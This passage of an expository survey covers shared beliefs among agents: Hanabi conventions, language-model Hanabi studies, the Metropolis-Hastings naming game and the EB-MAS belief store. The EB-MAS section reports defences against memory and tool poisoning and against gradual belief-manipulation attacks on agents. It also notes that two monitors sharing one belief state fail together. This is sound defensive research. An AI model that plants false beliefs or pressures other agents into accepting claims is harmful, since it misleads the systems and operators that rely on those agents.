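At level 1, agents can earn almost 21 points without any conventions. Adding levels doesn't help with every partner. When agents were paired with one program that relied on number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4. Agents also can't adapt to a partner during a game.

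Hanabi's rules force every hint to be true, but *a* can misreport the dock. A random sender would say "dock 3 is free" whether or not it was, so a level-1 hearer would ignore the message. In theory, higher levels would ignore it too, because a sender that expects to be ignored has no reason to prefer one message to another. A designer would have to choose a $\pi_0$ that reports honestly, or attach something like a signed camera image to the report.

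### Language models at Hanabi

Language models play Hanabi without agreed conventions, though most have probably been trained on text about the game. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people and over 23 for specialised search programs. Specialised training also helps language models, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a top score of 23 for small ones trained on the game.

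In one setup, Ramesh and colleagues had the game software list what each card could still be, given the hints so far. The prompt also included strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, but nearly all the models without step-by-step reasoning did worse.

The list alone may not have been what helped. In a side test on a single deal, removing a similar list from another prompt raised Grok-3-mini's average from 14.5 to 15.4. The model scored 16.1 with both the list and the instruction to calculate. These differences are small and come from ten runs, but they suggest that a model can be given a correct belief state and not use it.

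When each player had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew, scores fell by 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One player's notes could contradict another's.

The language models had less trouble with unfamiliar partners than the specialised agents did. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. The researchers tested only this pair of models, which may share conventions because both learned from human writing.

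Newer models are better at working out what their teammates are doing, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compared five models. GPT-5.4-mini misread teammates 32% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 misread them 11% of the time. Between these two models, the chance that three observers all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

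Agents that keep one public belief state share every error in it. This makes some tasks more likely to fail and others less likely. Suppose *a* and *b* are each wrong 20% of the time. If *b* is a backup and the job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. If the job needs both to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. One belief state therefore suits a crane and a truck that must meet at dock 3, but not two monitors meant to catch each other's mistakes.

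### The Metropolis-Hastings naming game

Two agents can also reach shared beliefs without shared rules or a shared calculation. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) describes the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, in which two agents agree on what to call things by proposing and accepting names. Both agents know they are looking at the same object, but each has its own view of it.

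1. The speaker draws a name at random from its own beliefs about what the object should be called.
2. The listener compares the proposed name $w'$ with its current name $w$ and accepts the proposal with probability *r*.
3. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its categories to fit the names it now uses, and the agents swap roles.

If $z_L$ is the listener's internal representation of the object, the acceptance probability is

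$$r=\min\left(1,\;\frac{P_L(z_L\mid w')}{P_L(z_L\mid w)}\right).$$

The listener always accepts a name that fits what it sees at least as well as its current one. If a name fits only half as well, the listener accepts it with probability one half. Nobody tells the agents whether they are right.

Suppose *a* and *b* need a name for a sloping strip by the gate, and start with no preference between "ramp" and "bay".

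| | "ramp" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| How probable *a*'s view is under this name | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| How probable *b*'s view is under this name | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Probability given both views | 60% | 40% |

Based on its own view, *a* proposes "ramp" 75% of the time. If *b* currently says "bay", it accepts "ramp" half the time, so it switches in 37.5% of those rounds. If *b* says "ramp", *a* proposes "bay" 25% of the time and *b* always accepts. In the long run, *b* therefore says "ramp" in 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 60% of rounds, which is the probability that someone with both views would assign to "ramp".

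This works because the speaker's evidence determines which names it proposes and the listener's evidence determines which ones it accepts. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a complicated distribution, would accept a proposal according to the ratio

$$\frac{P(w'\mid z_a,z_b)\;P(w\mid z_a)}{P(w\mid z_a,z_b)\;P(w'\mid z_a)}=\frac{P(z_b\mid w')}{P(z_b\mid w)}.$$

Agent *a*'s evidence cancels out, leaving a ratio that *b* can compute alone. The calculation assumes that the two views are independent once the name is fixed, so two agents sharing a camera would count its evidence twice.

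Taniguchi and colleagues tested the game on handwritten digits and photographs of fruit. The agents formed categories and shared names about as well as a single program with access to both agents' data.

*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people accept names in this way. Ten pairs of participants sat in separate rooms and sorted 15 coloured circles into categories labelled A to E. They then took turns proposing a label for each circle and accepting or rejecting the partner's proposal. Each participant made 45 such decisions for each of two sets of circles.

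The researchers estimated *r* for each decision from how the participant had sorted the circles. People's acceptance varied with *r*, and the formula predicted their decisions better than four simpler rules, including a constant chance of accepting. The study is small. Both partners saw the same circles, so it doesn't show that people successfully pool different information. It tested only how people accept names, though the theory also requires speakers to draw their proposals from their beliefs.

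That requirement is a form of sincerity. If *a* wants the strip to be called "ramp" and proposes nothing else, *b* has a 50% chance of accepting the name each round and, once it accepts, no opportunity to switch back. After five rounds, there is a 97% chance that *b* says "ramp". Even if *b*'s own view against the name had much more weight, *b* would eventually accept it, because the formula doesn't include how often *a* has repeated itself.

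### Belief stores for language models

A developer can also store an agent's beliefs outside the model, where other programs can read and check them. In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave models a graph of what each Hanabi player knew and thought the others knew. They focused on a situation where a partner's hint seems to mean "play this card" but the right move is to wait.

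A weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, chose correctly 80% of the time with the graph in its prompt and 10% of the time without it. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly about 20% of the time with or without the graph in its prompt. It chose correctly every time when a program used the graph to draw up three options for it to choose from.

Optional advice from the program could make a model less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in all 20 trials without the program's options and in all 20 when it had to pick from them, but in only 10% when it could ignore them. With a false graph in its prompt, it was correct in four trials out of ten, compared with six without a graph and ten with a correct one. In the graph comparison, only the difference between the false and correct graphs is too large to attribute to chance.

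In full games, adding agreed conventions to the prompt gave the highest average score, 6.4 points compared with 2.8 in the basic setup. But that average covers only five games, and a related version averaged 3.9 over 12 games.

Li and colleagues propose the most detailed design for such a store, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS), to make changes of belief auditable. Each agent has a graph of beliefs, and each belief has five entries: its strength, its uncertainty, its vulnerability to manipulation, the evidence for it, and the reliability of its source. Here, "belief" means a stored commitment that guides action, regardless of any beliefs the model itself may have.

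An incoming message changes the graph in three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model turns the message into a proposed change, such as strengthening "dock 3 is free" or linking two beliefs.
2. **Verify.** The system traces the evidence to its origin, and counts several reports with the same origin as one. It also looks for pressure, such as urgency or repetition without new evidence.
3. **Commit.** A filter called the Cognitive Firewall accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and records why.

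The largest change that the filter allows in a belief's strength is

$$\eta\,Q\,(1-u)\,(1-r),$$

where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* the agent's uncertainty about the claim, *r* the amount of pressure in the message and $\eta$ a scale set by the designer. With $\eta=1$ and *u* = 0.3, a calm report with a signed camera image (*Q* = 0.9, *r* = 0.1) could shift *b*'s belief by up to 0.57. Three urgent messages from one unknown source (*Q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.7) could shift it by only 0.06.

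The factor 1 − *u* is hard to defend. A dispatcher that knows nothing about dock 3 should learn the most from a good report, but the formula gives it the smallest change. A Bayesian agent, by contrast, changes its beliefs least when it is already nearly certain.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype in three ways.

| Test | Without EB-MAS | With EB-MAS | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,013 deceptive requests with images | 67.9% | 8.2% | 3.7% with a language model as the filter |
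| Attacker's tool chosen in 400 cases with planted tools and memories | 6.5% | 0% | 0% with a list of trusted tools |
| Unsupported belief stored in 240 four-round attacks | 30.8% | 0% | 8.3% with a classifier that checks origins |

In the first test, the language-model filter also blocked 25% of harmless requests, compared with 2.5% for EB-MAS. In the second, a simple list did just as well. The third test gives the best support for the design, because the failure rate went back to 30.8% when the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and gradual build-up. But the attacks consisted mostly of the tricks these checks are built to detect, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

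Much of the proposal remains untested. Li and colleagues want agents to predict how others' graphs will change and to discount agreement within a group when it seems coordinated, but they have only simulated parts of this, using assumed probabilities. They also haven't tested how the system handles forged evidence or a corrupted register of sources, or whether it can tell that a source is lying.

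### Sincerity, training and access

The three approaches make different demands on the agents.

| | Public belief state | Naming game | EB-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Every agent must follow the rulebook | Speakers must draw names from their own beliefs | Senders may lie, but the records of origin must be genuine |
| Common training | The same policy and random seed. Off-belief learning needs only the same method and $\pi_0$ | None, but both agents must follow the game's rules | None, but agents need compatible records |
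| Access to others' internals | None to what others privately see, but full knowledge of how they would act on it | None | An auditor needs to read the belief graph, but not the model |

A public belief state suits agents from a single developer, because the developer can give them all the same policy. The naming game could work between two companies' agents, as long as neither company gains from a particular name. EB-MAS is the only one of the three designed for rival hauliers that might lie to each other. Each haulier could keep its graph private and still use the filter. If the hauliers opened their graphs to an auditor, the auditor would also have to check that the models act on them; Llama often failed to act on the advice drawn from Sun and colleagues' graph.
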